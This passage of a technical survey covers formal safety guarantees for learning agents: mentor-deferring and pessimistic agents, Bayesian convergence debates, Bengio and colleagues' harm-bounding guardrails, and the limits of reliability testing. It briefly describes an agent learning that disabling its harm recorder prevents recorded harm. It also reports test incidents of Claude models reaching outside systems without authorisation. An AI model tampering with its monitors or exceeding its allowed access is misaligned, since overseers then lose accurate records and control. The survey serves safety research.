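the agent never causes E for the first time at any step of an infinite run. E can then happen first only on an action the mentor chooses.

For a 99% guarantee when c_E and w(μ) are both 0.001, 1 − β can be at most 10^(−8), so the agent must consider environments that cover all but a hundred-millionth of its belief. Cohen and Hutter suggest that an initial period under the mentor's control can make w(μ) much larger. If w(μ) reaches 1/2, the limit on 1 − β rises to 5 × 10^(−6).

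The designers don't have to describe E to the agent, but the agent's class must contain the true environment and its altered copies, including μ_E. Designers who can't describe E also can't calculate c_E, so they don't know how close to 1 β has to be. The protection covers only the first occurrence of E, so if the mentor causes E once, the theorem puts no limit on repetitions.

This agent also has, with probability one, a value that ends up at least as high as the mentor's and a probability of deferring that tends to zero. It can even do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads pays 1 and tails pays 1/2. For every β, the long-run share of heads under the pessimistic agent is above one half.

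Cohen and Hutter use both kinds of guarantee in one agent. They accept convergence with probability one for reward, because a late improvement does no permanent damage, but they bound the total probability of the disaster over the whole run.

### Regret from the starting state

Both agents can do worse than a mentor who would have avoided their mistakes and still meet their reward guarantees. Kosoy measures regret against the best policy followed from the start of the run, so the regret includes all the reward lost by entering a trap.

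The delegative agent begins with a finite list of hypotheses, each consisting of an MDP and a policy for the advisor (Kosoy's term for the mentor). The advisor must be "ε-sane", meaning that it never takes an action that reduces the value attainable in the long run, and in every state it takes an optimal long-run action with probability above ε. The agent samples a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the best policy for that hypothesis, but it takes an action itself only if the advisor would sometimes take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor.

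To avoid delegating forever, the agent discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold. It might discard the true one, so some risk remains. The threshold and other settings depend on the discount γ, so the agent has to know its time scale in advance.

Kosoy proves that the expected regret, as a fraction of the largest possible value, is at most a constant times (1 − γ)^(1/4). With probability tending to 1 as γ approaches 1, the number of delegations grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Making the time scale 1/(1 − γ) ten thousand times longer therefore divides the regret bound by ten and multiplies the number of delegations by ten. If an agent that enters a trap early loses half the attainable value, an expected regret of 0.01 means that its chance of entering one early is at most 2%.

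The constant is large. With ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and a loss of about ten steps' reward for each reversible error, the bound is vacuous until the time scale exceeds about 300 million steps, even if the unspecified constant in the theorem is set to 1.

The agent can do much better than its advisor. In a bandit, no action is a trap, so an advisor that pulls arms at random is ε-sane if ε is small enough. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would have constant regret per step, but Kosoy's agent learns which arm is best.

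### Similar states and the number of questions

An agent can in principle ask for advice about every state if there are finitely many, but an agent that never meets exactly the same situation twice has to apply advice about one situation to others.

In earlier work on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent that rarely asks for help cannot always match its mentor's chance of survival. Suppose the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and advice about one section reveals nothing about the others. The wrong action's chance of causing a catastrophe is 1 in 40,000 on average and peaks at 1 in 20,000 in the middle of a section. If an agent faces a million random points and asks about only 1,000 of them, it has no advice for at least 90% of the sections. It guesses wrong half the time in those sections, which makes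 about 450,000 wrong actions. Their risks add up to about 11, so the agent's chance of survival is around 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor is certain to survive. More generally, if the number of questions grows more slowly than the length of the run, the gap between the mentor's chance of survival and the agent's can approach 1.

The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that ordinary online learning can handle. Plaut and colleagues also assume "local generalization", which means that using the mentor's action from one state in another raises the danger by at most a constant L times the distance between the states. For example, a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray should call for much the same treatment as a 3 mm spot.

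Their agent predicts what the mentor would do. It acts on the prediction if it has already seen the mentor take that action in a nearby state. Otherwise it asks the mentor. The predictions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the requirement that the state be nearby limits how dangerous each mistake can be. The product of these two limits bounds the total excess risk, and it tends to zero as the planned run gets longer.

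Plaut and colleagues extend this in the later paper to MDPs with irreversible changes and infinitely many states. They run the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting state and compare their total rewards. If the agent ends up in a state that gives a reward of 0 forever while the mentor reaches one that gives 1 per step, the agent's regret over T steps is T − 1. The proof bounds how far the agent's distribution over states can drift from the mentor's. If the total excess risk over the run is at most r, the loss at each step from being in worse states is at most r, and the regret is at most (T + 1)r. To limit this loss to about 1% of the reward, the agent must keep its total excess risk over the whole run near 1%.

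When states are described by n numbers, the bounds on both regret and questions grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. For T = 1,000,000 steps, this expression is about 32,000 when n = 1 and 530,000 when n = 10. At n = 10, halving the average regret takes a run about four million times as long. The bounds worsen with n because covering a space with more dimensions takes more questions.

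The agent must also know T in advance. Plaut and colleagues say that a standard doubling trick removes this requirement, and it does when regret only has to grow more slowly than T. When harm is irreversible, though, the excess risks of all the phases add up. The bounds for successive phases shrink geometrically, so their sum is finite, but it is several times the bound for the first phase, about six times for n = 1. The sum is small only if the first phase is long.

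Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It has to measure distances between states perfectly. This amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation, which is still a major open problem.

An agent that matches its mentor perfectly is still only as safe as the mentor. A mentor with a one in 100,000 chance of making an irreversible mistake at every step has about a one in 22,000 chance of getting through a million steps without one. In their earlier paper, Plaut and colleagues recommend that, for any high-stakes use, the mentor be almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better not to deploy the agent if no such mentor exists.

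## Whose probability is one?

The pessimistic agent's safety guarantee holds under the true environment's probabilities, provided the agent's class contains that environment. Other theorems use probabilities from the agent's prior, so an agent can succeed with probability one under its prior yet fail in the true environment.

### From the prior to each environment

Suppose an agent gives each environment ν in a countable class a positive weight w(ν). By the agent's own beliefs, the probability of an event E is the weighted sum

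ξ^π(E) = w(ν₁) · ν₁^π(E) + w(ν₂) · ν₂^π(E) + …

Let E be the event that the agent fails to converge. "The agent converges with probability one" can mean that ν^π(E) = 0 for every environment in the class, or only that ξ^π(E) = 0. In a countable class the two are equivalent. No term is larger than the whole sum, so

ν^π(E) ≤ ξ^π(E)/w(ν),

and if ξ^π(E) is zero, so is ν^π(E), however small the weight.

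A 5% chance of failure under the prior doesn't carry over as well to individual environments. If an environment has weight 1/1000, the inequality bounds its failure probability by 50, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. To guarantee 95% success there, the failure probability under the prior would have to be at most 0.00005.

Joseph Doob proved the classic convergence theorem of this kind in 1949. The theorem assumes that a hypothesis is drawn from the agent's prior and then generates independent observations. If different hypotheses predict different distributions, then under a mild technical condition the posterior concentrates on the drawn hypothesis with probability one. Convergence can still fail on a set of hypotheses whose total prior probability is zero, but no hypothesis with positive weight can belong to such a set. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm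 from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use countability to turn Doob's result into convergence for each hypothesis with positive weight. In an uncountable class, every single hypothesis may have weight zero, so the theorem may not guarantee convergence for any particular one.

### Where the link breaks

A uniform prior over a coin's bias gives every exact bias probability zero, but the posterior still converges to the true bias. David Freedman proved in 1963 that, with finitely many possible outcomes, the posterior converges to the truth if the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of it. With infinitely many outcomes, convergence can fail. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) recounts Freedman's result that, for any two hypotheses, there is a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the first but makes the agent certain of the second when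 the first is true.

For example, let F be the distribution of the number of tosses a fair coin takes to land heads, and let G be the corresponding distribution for a coin that lands heads with probability 1/4. The agent gives G probability 1/2 and spreads the rest over capped versions of F. The kth version gives numbers above k probability zero and has a weight proportional to exp(−4^k). These versions come arbitrarily close to F, so every neighbourhood of F has positive probability.

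Now suppose F is true. After 1,000 observations, the data typically favour F over G by a factor of about e^288. But the largest number observed is typically about 10, which rules out every version with a lower cap. The
remaining versions have a combined prior weight of only about e^(−1,000,000), so the agent is almost certain of G. The exponent of the evidence grows in proportion to the number of observations, but the exponent of the penalty from the low prior weight grows roughly with the square of that number, so the agent never corrects its error.

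In such problems, other priors give posteriors that converge whichever hypothesis is true, but a prior that covers every hypothesis doesn't always do this. Diaconis and Freedman returned to the question in 1986, and Bengio and colleagues still call identifying the truths for which a posterior converges "a delicate problem."

### Convergence as a defence of Bayesian reasoning

Critics of Bayesian statistics objected that its conclusions depend on each person's choice of prior. Leonard Savage answered in 1954 that shared evidence brings the opinions of people with different priors closer together. Blackwell and Dubins proved a stronger result in 1962. If two agents agree on which events have probability zero and see the same data, then under either agent's prior, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event tends to zero with probability one. Gaifman and Snir proved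 related theorems in 1982 for hypotheses stated in a formal language.

Agreeing on which events have probability zero is a strong requirement. Someone certain that a coin is fair and someone certain that it lands heads one time in three will never converge. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, suggest that each give some weight to the other's view. If the first person gives the second view a probability of 1% and that view is true, they will typically consider the two equally likely after about 80 tosses.

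These theorems describe what agents expect of themselves. Zaffora Blando, in *Pride and Probability*, stresses that there is no external guarantee of success. She cites Brian Skyrms's defence that a Bayesian can't sensibly ask why the truth should lie outside a set of probability zero. The probability is the agent's own degree of belief, so the agent already believes that the truth lies outside that set. According to Belot, John Earman's *Bayes or Bust?* (1992) is among the works that pointed out how little this guarantees about what will actually happen.

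### Belot's objection

Belot argues that the theorems are a liability, because they force agents to be certain of success even at tasks where failure is typical. Suppose an agent watches an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and has to judge whether it is all 0s from some point on. The agent gives prior probability 1/2 to the sequence coming from a fair coin tossed forever. It gives the other 1/2 to the coin being fair for the first n tosses and every later result being 0, where n is 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, and so on. Once a 1 has appeared, Bayes' rule implies that the agent thinks "all 0s from some point on" more likely than not exactly when the current run of 0s is longer than everything before it.

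This agent's prior assigns probability 1 to its success. A fair coin gives a 1 at toss m followed by m + 1 zeros with probability 2^(−m−2). These probabilities have a finite sum, so by the first Borel-Cantelli lemma, only finitely many such runs mislead the agent, with probability 1. If the sequence is all 0s from some point on, that final run eventually becomes longer than everything before it.

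But suppose the 1s come at positions 1, 4, 10, 22 and so on, each position being two more than twice the last. Each run of 0s is then one digit longer than the whole sequence before it, and another 1 always follows, so the agent never stops changing its mind.

In topology, a set of binary sequences is nowhere dense if every finite string can be extended to a finite string that no sequence in the set begins with. A set is meagre if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, and comeagre if its complement is meagre. Belot calls a property typical if the sequences that have it form a comeagre set.

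Comeagre sets can be described by a game in which two players build an infinite sequence, taking turns to add a finite block of bits. A set is comeagre exactly when the second player can always force the sequence into it. Here, the second player can add a run of 0s longer than the whole sequence so far, then a 1, on every turn. The sequences on which the agent fails therefore form a comeagre set, although the agent assigns that set probability zero.

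Belot proves the same for every prior that is open-minded about the question, meaning that after any finite data, some further data would raise the probability of "yes" to at least 1/2 and other data would lower it below 1/2. Priors that aren't open-minded also fail on infinitely many sequences. Adding some weight for the sequence with 1s at 1, 4, 10 and 22 would let the agent learn to recognise it, but the new prior would fail on other sequences. Since the agent must still assign probability zero to failing, Belot accuses Bayesianism of "forbidding a reasonable epistemological modesty".

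A related problem affects every prior, open-minded or not. If a forecaster announces a chance of snow each day, and it snows exactly when the forecast is below 50%, the forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points every day. Yet Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that Bayesian forecasters are certain that their forecasts will match the observed frequencies in the long run. Lattimore and Hutter's environment works the same way, calculating a policy's next action and rewarding any other action.

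### Is topology the right measure of size?

In the two-player game, the second player can also add 1s until the sequence is 99% 1s, then add 0s until it is only 1% 1s, with more extreme limits on each turn. The set of sequences whose frequency of 1s forever swings arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 is therefore comeagre. Cisewski and colleagues use this to argue that the topological standard is self-defeating. Someone who gave every meagre set probability zero would be certain that frequencies never settle, whatever they had observed. Even a weaker rule that only forbade giving a meagre set probability one would exclude the ordinary model of a fair coin, because the sequences whose frequency of heads tends to 1/2 form a meagre set but have probability one by the strong law of large numbers.

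Cisewski and colleagues infer both rules from Belot's argument, which does not state them explicitly. In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, Huttegger argues more generally that topology is a theory of closeness and probability is a theory of rational belief. Huttegger also notes that no prior can be open-minded about every set. Such a prior would have to give every sequence positive probability, which is possible for only countably many sequences.

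Huttegger adds that nobody observes an infinite sequence, and that they matter only as approximations to long finite ones. In the example of the 0s, the chance that a fair coin ever starts a misleading run with a 1 at toss 20 or later is at most one in two million. An agent can use a claim like this, though it still depends on the coin being fair.

The replies refute the idea that comeagre sets should have positive probability. But the agent is still certain that nobody is choosing the sequence with its prior in mind. That certainty is reasonable when a coin generates the sequence, but much less reasonable when the sequence comes from an opponent who can read the agent's program.

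### Success on every admissible history

In *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996), Kevin Kelly asks for methods that succeed on every history that background knowledge allows. No method, Bayesian or not, can do this for the question about 0s. An opponent can add 0s until the method answers "yes", then 1s until it answers "no", and so on. If the method ever stops changing its answer, it is wrong on the sequence that continues with the same digit forever.

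Background knowledge can make the question solvable. Suppose we know that a sequence never has more than 100 consecutive 0s unless it ends in 0s forever. Then a method that answers "yes" while the current run of 0s is longer than 100, and "no" otherwise, succeeds on every sequence consistent with that knowledge, without using probability.

Kelly's demand is usually too strict for learning about chances, because even an arm that gives a reward with probability 0.6 could never give one. Statistical learning has to exclude some possible histories as improbable.

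### Countable additivity

Zaffora Blando reports that Kelly blames Bayesian immodesty on countable additivity. This axiom requires that, for an infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs equals the sum of their probabilities. Finite additivity requires this only for finite lists.

The first Borel-Cantelli lemma needs countable additivity. One proof bounds the probability of at least one failure from stage n onward by the sum of infinitely many failure probabilities. Finite additivity gives this bound only up to some last stage. Another proof counts failures, and it needs countable additivity to add up infinitely many expected contributions.

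Cisewski and colleagues discuss a random change point N that is certain to be a finite whole number, although each particular value has probability zero. This is possible only if the probability isn't countably additive. Let Aₖ be the event that N is at most k. Each Aₖ has probability zero, so the probabilities sum to zero. But whatever value N takes, Aₖ occurs for every k from N onward. Infinitely many of the events therefore occur with probability one, whereas the first Borel–Cantelli lemma would give probability zero.

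Hoeffding's bound for 600 pulls doesn't need countable additivity, because it concerns a finite experiment. A high-probability bound that covers all times simultaneously usually does need it. The proof of Ville's inequality, for example, establishes a bound up to each finite time, then uses countable additivity to extend it to the whole run.

In *Bayesian humility*, Elga (2015) answers Belot by rejecting countable additivity as a requirement of rationality. In Elga's example, one coin lands heads 10% of the time up to some change point and 90% of the time afterwards, and another coin does the reverse. The agent thinks each coin is equally likely to be the one tossed. After a long series with about 10% heads, the agent is almost certain that the long-run frequency will be 90%, because it remains certain that the change is still to come. But if the long-run frequency is 10%, the data will eventually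 show about 10% heads, and the agent will become almost certain of the wrong frequency. Elga concludes that an agent can rationally expect its opinions not to converge to the truth.

Cisewski and colleagues dispute that this agent is modest, because at every finite stage it is certain that the change hasn't happened and almost certain that its current opinion is right. It can never learn otherwise. Gong et al. call such beliefs deceptive because they converge to certainty about something false. Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, finds the further drawback that no computable probability measure is finitely but not countably additive.

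Giving up countable additivity would weaken theorems about learners even more. The probabilities of finite histories may then not determine the probabilities of events that depend on the whole infinite run, so knowing the policy and the environment's step-by-step probabilities may not be enough to tell whether the learner converges with probability one.

### Random sequences

Zaffora Blando keeps countable additivity and asks where Belot's problem arises. Some classes of questions are close to continuous, which means, roughly, that finite data nearly determine the answer. For several such classes, Zaffora Blando proves that agents succeed on a comeagre set of sequences. Every sufficiently complex class, however, contains questions on which success is atypical.

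Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) describe the successful sequences directly in *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*. For agents whose priors a program can calculate, the sequences that guarantee convergence are the algorithmically random ones, which pass every statistical test of a certain computable kind.

One standard form of test is a computable version of the first Borel-Cantelli lemma. A program lists events whose probabilities have a finite sum, and a sequence passes if it belongs to only finitely many of them. The misleading runs of 0s form such a list under the agent's prior. The sequence with 1s at positions 1, 4, 10, 22 and so on belongs to infinitely many of these events, so it isn't random under that prior.

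This describes the failures more informatively than calling them a set of probability zero. But what counts as random still depends on the prior. A sequence in which a third of the bits are 1s can be random for a coin with that bias, but not for a fair coin. In *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, Zaffora Blando interprets agreement about which sequences are random as agreement about the global regularities to expect in the data. Such agreement lets two agents reach a consensus but can't ensure that the world has those regularities.

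### When the truth is outside the class

The clearest failures occur when the agent's prior leaves out the truth. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that considers only two biases for a fair coin, such as 60% and 40% heads. If the agent starts with equal weights, it becomes 98% sure of the 60% bias after seeing ten more heads than tails, and 98% sure of the 40% bias after seeing ten more tails than heads. Because the coin is fair, both happen infinitely often with probability one. The posterior never settles, and its swings grow more extreme as the data accumulate.

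The same mistake can make a learner fail despite a good guarantee. Suppose arm A is known to succeed with probability 0.45, and the learner believes that arm B succeeds with probability either 0.6 or 0.4. If either value is correct, Thompson sampling converges to the better arm. But suppose B actually succeeds with probability 0.5. Whenever B's failures outnumber its successes by 30, the learner tries B only about once in 190,000 steps. Such stretches keep recurring and getting longer, so over a long run the learner chooses A, the worse arm, almost all the time.

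Fixing δ in advance does not protect against the truth lying outside the hypotheses considered. If a coin lands heads with probability either 60% or 40%, guessing which from the majority result of 150 tosses is correct with probability at least 95%, by Hoeffding's inequality. If the coin is fair, both possible answers are wrong. The bounds on harm that Bengio and colleagues derive from a posterior also require the prior to give the truth positive weight.

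The posterior may still converge in some sense when every hypothesis is wrong. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent observations, the total posterior probability of the set of hypotheses closest to the truth in relative entropy (Kullback-Leibler divergence) tends to one. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, gives sufficient conditions for convergence when the observations also depend on one another in complex ways.

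The closest hypothesis can still lead the learner to the wrong action. If the learner believes that B pays with probability 0.7 or 0.4 and the true value is 0.5, 0.4 is closer. The learner's posterior settles on 0.4, so the learner prefers A although B is better.

A larger class is less likely to leave out the true environment, but it has to spread the prior more thinly. If a million environments have equal weight, then to derive a 95% guarantee in each of them from its prior, an agent must bring its overall failure probability down to one in 20 million. A guarantee with probability one needs no such adjustment, but the agent may take far longer to find out which environment it is in.

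## Bounding harm at the moment of decision

An agent about to act has to judge from a fixed amount of data whether the action is safe enough. Bengio and colleagues study a guardrail program that calculates an upper bound on the probability that the action causes harm and blocks the action if the bound exceeds a threshold. They prove one bound that holds almost surely after some unknown amount of data, and another that holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.

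A theory here is a hypothesis that gives a probability to every possible observation and, for each action, a probability of harm. Suppose ten theories fit the data equally well. Nine put the probability of harm at 0.1% and the tenth puts it at 50%. The average is about 5%, which understates the danger by a factor of ten if the tenth theory is true. The highest of the ten figures can't understate it. In a large class, though, some theory will predict harm from almost any action, so a useful guardrail has to exclude theories that the data have made implausible.

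### A bound that holds eventually

For independent observations from one fixed distribution, the guardrail can use what Bengio and colleagues call a cautious theory. For a given action, this is the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. They assume a countable class of distinct theories and a prior that gives the true one positive weight. Then, with probability one, there is an N, the same for every action, such that from the Nth observation on, the true probability of harm is at most the probability the cautious theory predicts.

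The proof is short. Let w(τ) be the current posterior of theory τ and H(τ) its probability of harm, and let τ* be the true theory and τ_c the cautious one. By Doob's theorem, w(τ*) tends to 1, so from some point on no other theory has a higher posterior. Then

w(τ*) · H(τ_c) ≥ w(τ_c) · H(τ_c) ≥ w(τ*) · H(τ*).

The left inequality holds because the true theory has the highest posterior, and the right one because the cautious theory has the largest product. Dividing by w(τ*) gives the bound.

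Before N, the bound can be badly wrong. Suppose there are only two theories. The probability of harm is 10% under the alarming theory, which has a prior of 0.001, and 0.1% under the reassuring theory, which has a prior of 0.999. Each observation is a 0 or a 1, and the probability of a 1 is 0.6 under the alarming theory and 0.5 under the reassuring one. At the start, the product of prior and harm probability is 0.0001 for the alarming theory and 0.000999 for the reassuring one. The reassuring theory counts as the cautious one because its product is larger, so the guardrail reports a risk of 0.1%. If the alarming theory is true, the real risk is 100 times as high, and it typically takes about 114 observations for that theory's product to become the larger one.

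As with a learner's last failure, an observer can't tell when N has passed, and no fixed number of observations is enough in every case. If the alarming theory gave 1 a probability of 0.501 instead of 0.6, the same correction would typically take more than a million observations. Bengio and colleagues mention that one can derive convergence rates under further assumptions about the theories, but their theorem doesn't include a rate.

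### A bound that holds at every step

An agent's choices affect what it observes, so its data are rarely independent draws from one distribution. Two theories may also make the same predictions for everything observed so far but different predictions for the future, in which case the posterior may never converge on the true theory. Bengio and colleagues' second bound requires only that the true theory's posterior probability is unlikely to fall very far.

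The safety guarantee for Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent relies on the same fact, which follows from Ville's inequality because the inverse of that posterior never rises in expectation. Each observation multiplies the inverse by the probability that the agent's whole mixture of theories gave to the observation, divided by the probability that the true theory gave to it. Averaging over the true probabilities cancels the denominator and leaves the mixture's total probability, which is at most 1. Hence

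P(w(τ*) ever falls below δ · w₀(τ*)) ≤ δ,

where w₀(τ*) is the prior of the true theory.

This bound can't be improved much. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.001, the first observation is a 1 with probability 5% under the true theory and 100% under its only rival, and the theories agree about everything afterwards. Then in 5% of runs, the true theory's posterior drops to about 0.00005 after one observation and stays there.

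The simplest way to turn this into a bound on harm is to divide by the lowest posterior that the true theory is likely to have. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

H(τ*) ≤ [largest value of w(τ) · H(τ)] / (δ · w₀(τ*)).

With a prior of 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the denominator is 0.00005, so the guardrail multiplies the largest product by 20,000. In the example with two theories, the first bound is about 20, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The guardrail can certify a risk below 1% only if every theory's product is below one in two million.

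Bengio and colleagues' stronger version ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. It then takes the highest probability of harm that any kept theory assigns, without multiplying it by anything. The combined posterior is never more than 1, so the true theory τ* is kept whenever its posterior w(τ*) is at least α. If α is below δ · w₀(τ*), this holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever τ* is kept, the highest probability of harm among the kept theories is an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

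With the same prior and δ, α must be below 0.00005. In the two-theory example, the guardrail keeps both theories at the start and reports a risk of 10%, which is correct if the alarming theory is true. If the reassuring theory is true, the guardrail typically needs about 150 observations to drop the alarming one, and until then it overstates the risk a hundredfold.

The list can also be very long, and a single theory on it that predicts harm is enough to block an action. If the most probable theory has a posterior of 0.1, Bengio and colleagues' inequality limits the list to about 46,000 theories. A direct count lowers this limit to about 18,000, because each theory on the list must have at least α of the list's total posterior, and at most 90% of that total is left for theories other than the most probable one.

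Choosing α requires a lower bound on the prior of the true theory, although nobody knows which theory is true. If the designers think that prior could be as low as one in a million, α has to be below 5 × 10^(−8) for the same δ.

The guarantee covers the whole run, so an agent can rely on it whenever it has to decide. But the allowed risks still add up. Suppose an agent takes at most T actions, and takes each one only if its bound on harm is at most C. The chance that any of them causes harm is at most

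δ + T · C.

The first term covers runs where the bound fails at some step, and the second covers harm from actions whose true risk is at most C. For a total risk of 1% over a million actions, one could set δ to 0.5% and C to five in a billion.

### When the record of harm is wrong

Recorded harm can differ from actual harm. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that make the same predictions about everything except harm, which the first defines as what actually occurs and the second as what the recording system reports. As long as the system works, the data fit both theories equally well, so the ratio of their posteriors never changes. If the system fails, its false reports are evidence, perhaps decisive, for the second theory.

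An agent that relied on the most probable theory might therefore learn that disabling the recorder prevents harm. The guardrail with the list offers some protection because, for a small enough α, the list is very likely to contain both theories until the recorder first fails. If the first theory counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. As with Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, the protection applies to the first occurrence, before misleading data arrive.

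### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit with ten arms. Each arm is described by ten features, each 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten 0s and 1s determines which features count toward the reward, and an arm's mean reward is the number of those features it has. The reward varies around that mean with a standard deviation of 1. The agent knows each arm's features but initially considers all 1,024 possible lists equally likely.

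The bandit explodes and ends the episode if a reward exceeds a threshold, which Bengio and colleagues set at the average mean reward of the best arm. An arm whose mean equals the threshold explodes half the time, and one whose mean is 1.28 lower explodes 10% of the time. The agent prefers arms with high expected reward, but the best arms are also the most likely to explode. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail blocks every arm.

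They ran 10,000 episodes and compared four ways to estimate the risk of an arm, each with several blocking thresholds C:

| Guardrail's estimate of harm | What happened |
|---|---|
| The true probability, which a real guardrail wouldn't know | almost no deaths at low C, many at C = 0.1 |
| The average over the posterior | no deaths at low C, frequent deaths and generally less reward than with the true probability at higher C |
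| The cautious theory from the first bound | few deaths but little reward |
| The highest probability on the list from the second bound | few deaths and little reward when α is near 0, frequent deaths when α is near 1 |

At C = 0.1, even an agent that knows the risk exactly is unlikely to survive for long. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the agent would survive 25 steps only about 7% of the time.

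For the list, α controls the tradeoff between deaths and reward. Raising α lets the agent pull more arms and collect more reward, but at C = 0.1 deaths eventually come so early that reward starts to fall. At intermediate values of α, the list does about as well as the plain posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse.

Each hidden list has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees a valid bound with probability at least 1 − 1,024α. A 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005, and above about 0.001 there is no guarantee. The guarantee is therefore useful only at cautious settings, where the guardrail blocks almost everything. The cautious theory is similarly restrictive here, and its theorem doesn't apply because the agent's policy changes, so the data aren't identically distributed.

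In a separate test, the agent pulled arms at random for 10,000 episodes without explosions or blocked actions. For larger α, the bound from the list held much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true risk of 50%, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk when α was large, and most of its successes came from less dangerous actions. A guardrail whose bound holds 95% of the time on average can therefore still underestimate the risk of most of the actions it is meant to block.

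The experiment also avoids most of the practical difficulties. With 1,024 theories, a computer can calculate the posterior exactly, and the prior includes the true theory. Bengio and colleagues list what a real guardrail would still need, including an efficient way to estimate posteriors and find cautious theories, and a way to turn ordinary-language descriptions of harm into probabilities. If a neural network estimates the risk, the agent might also learn to choose actions that exploit the network's errors.

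### What testing without failures can show

A more familiar way to bound harm is to test a system many times and see whether it fails. Suppose it fails independently with probability p in each trial. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is below 5% if p is above about 3/n. So 3,000 trials without a failure give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. To show that the risk per action is below five in a billion, as in the example of a million actions, we would need 600 million trials without a failure.

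The 95% describes the test, not the probability that the system is safe, which also depends on a prior. With a uniform prior over p, a system that has completed n trials without a failure has probability (n + 1)/(2n + 1) of completing another n without one, which is barely more than one half when n is large.

The tester also has to fix the number of trials, n, beforehand. A system with a 0.2% failure rate passes 3,000 trials in a row only about once in 400 attempts. But by the second Borel-Cantelli lemma, a tester who starts again after every failure will, with probability one, eventually see 3,000 successes in a row.

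In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider systems, such as aircraft controls, that must have at most a one in a billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. At exactly that rate, one copy of the system would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than required would take three times as long, even if no copy failed during the test.

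Repairing faults during testing doesn't help enough. In data that Butler and Finelli take from an earlier experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program, running at ten inputs per second, would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement, and the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to show up.

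Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Such dependence is hard to detect in more reliable systems. If joint failures occur once in ten million hours, there is about a 92% chance that none will occur in a hundred-year test.

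Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the levels of reliability one can scientifically justify are "relatively modest". But Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all. Testing could also work for a system that receives one input per day, if testers can check each input in a tenth of a second. By Butler and Finelli's figures, testing such a system would take only 1.3 years to reach the level that takes over a million years for an aircraft control system.

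A count of failures also depends on how reliably testers detect them. If testers detect only a fraction d of failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(dn). At a 10% detection rate, 3,000 apparent successes show only that the failure rate is below 1%.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case where the record of incidents was incomplete. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which its Claude models might have reached the internet, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to outside systems. It had missed another set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar severity. Dividing the number of incidents by 481 million would not give a valid failure rate, because the transcripts came from many different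 kinds of task and many had no connection to the internet.

### "Almost surely safe" responses

"Almost surely" can also describe a constraint that a system meets on nearly every run, with no learning or convergence involved. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) use it this way in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, which deals with programs that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A cost function scores how harmful each token is in its context, and a response is safe if its total cost stays within a budget.

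Ji and colleagues require every response to stay within the cost budget, except on a set of probability zero. A limit on the average cost would be weaker. With a budget of 10, a model could meet that limit by giving responses with a cost of 0 nine times in ten and 100 the rest of the time.

Ji and colleagues do this by adding the remaining budget to the state of the MDP. Each token uses up some of the budget, and once none is left, the response receives an infinite penalty. They prove that if an optimal policy for this problem has a finite expected cost, it is almost surely safe, because any positive chance of an infinite penalty would make the expected cost infinite. Responses have a maximum length and there are finitely many tokens, so "almost surely safe" here means that the policy can't produce an unsafe response. They paraphrase "almost surely" as "with a probability approaching one",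 which is weaker than what they prove.

The theorem assumes that the cost function is given and that at least one response to the prompt stays within the budget. It applies only to an exact optimum. Ji and colleagues' program, InferenceGuard, approximates the optimum by sampling several continuations from the language model and keeping the most promising ones. A small neural network predicts whether each continuation will stay within the budget. The search may never sample a safe response, and they acknowledge that the theory doesn't determine how many samples the search needs.

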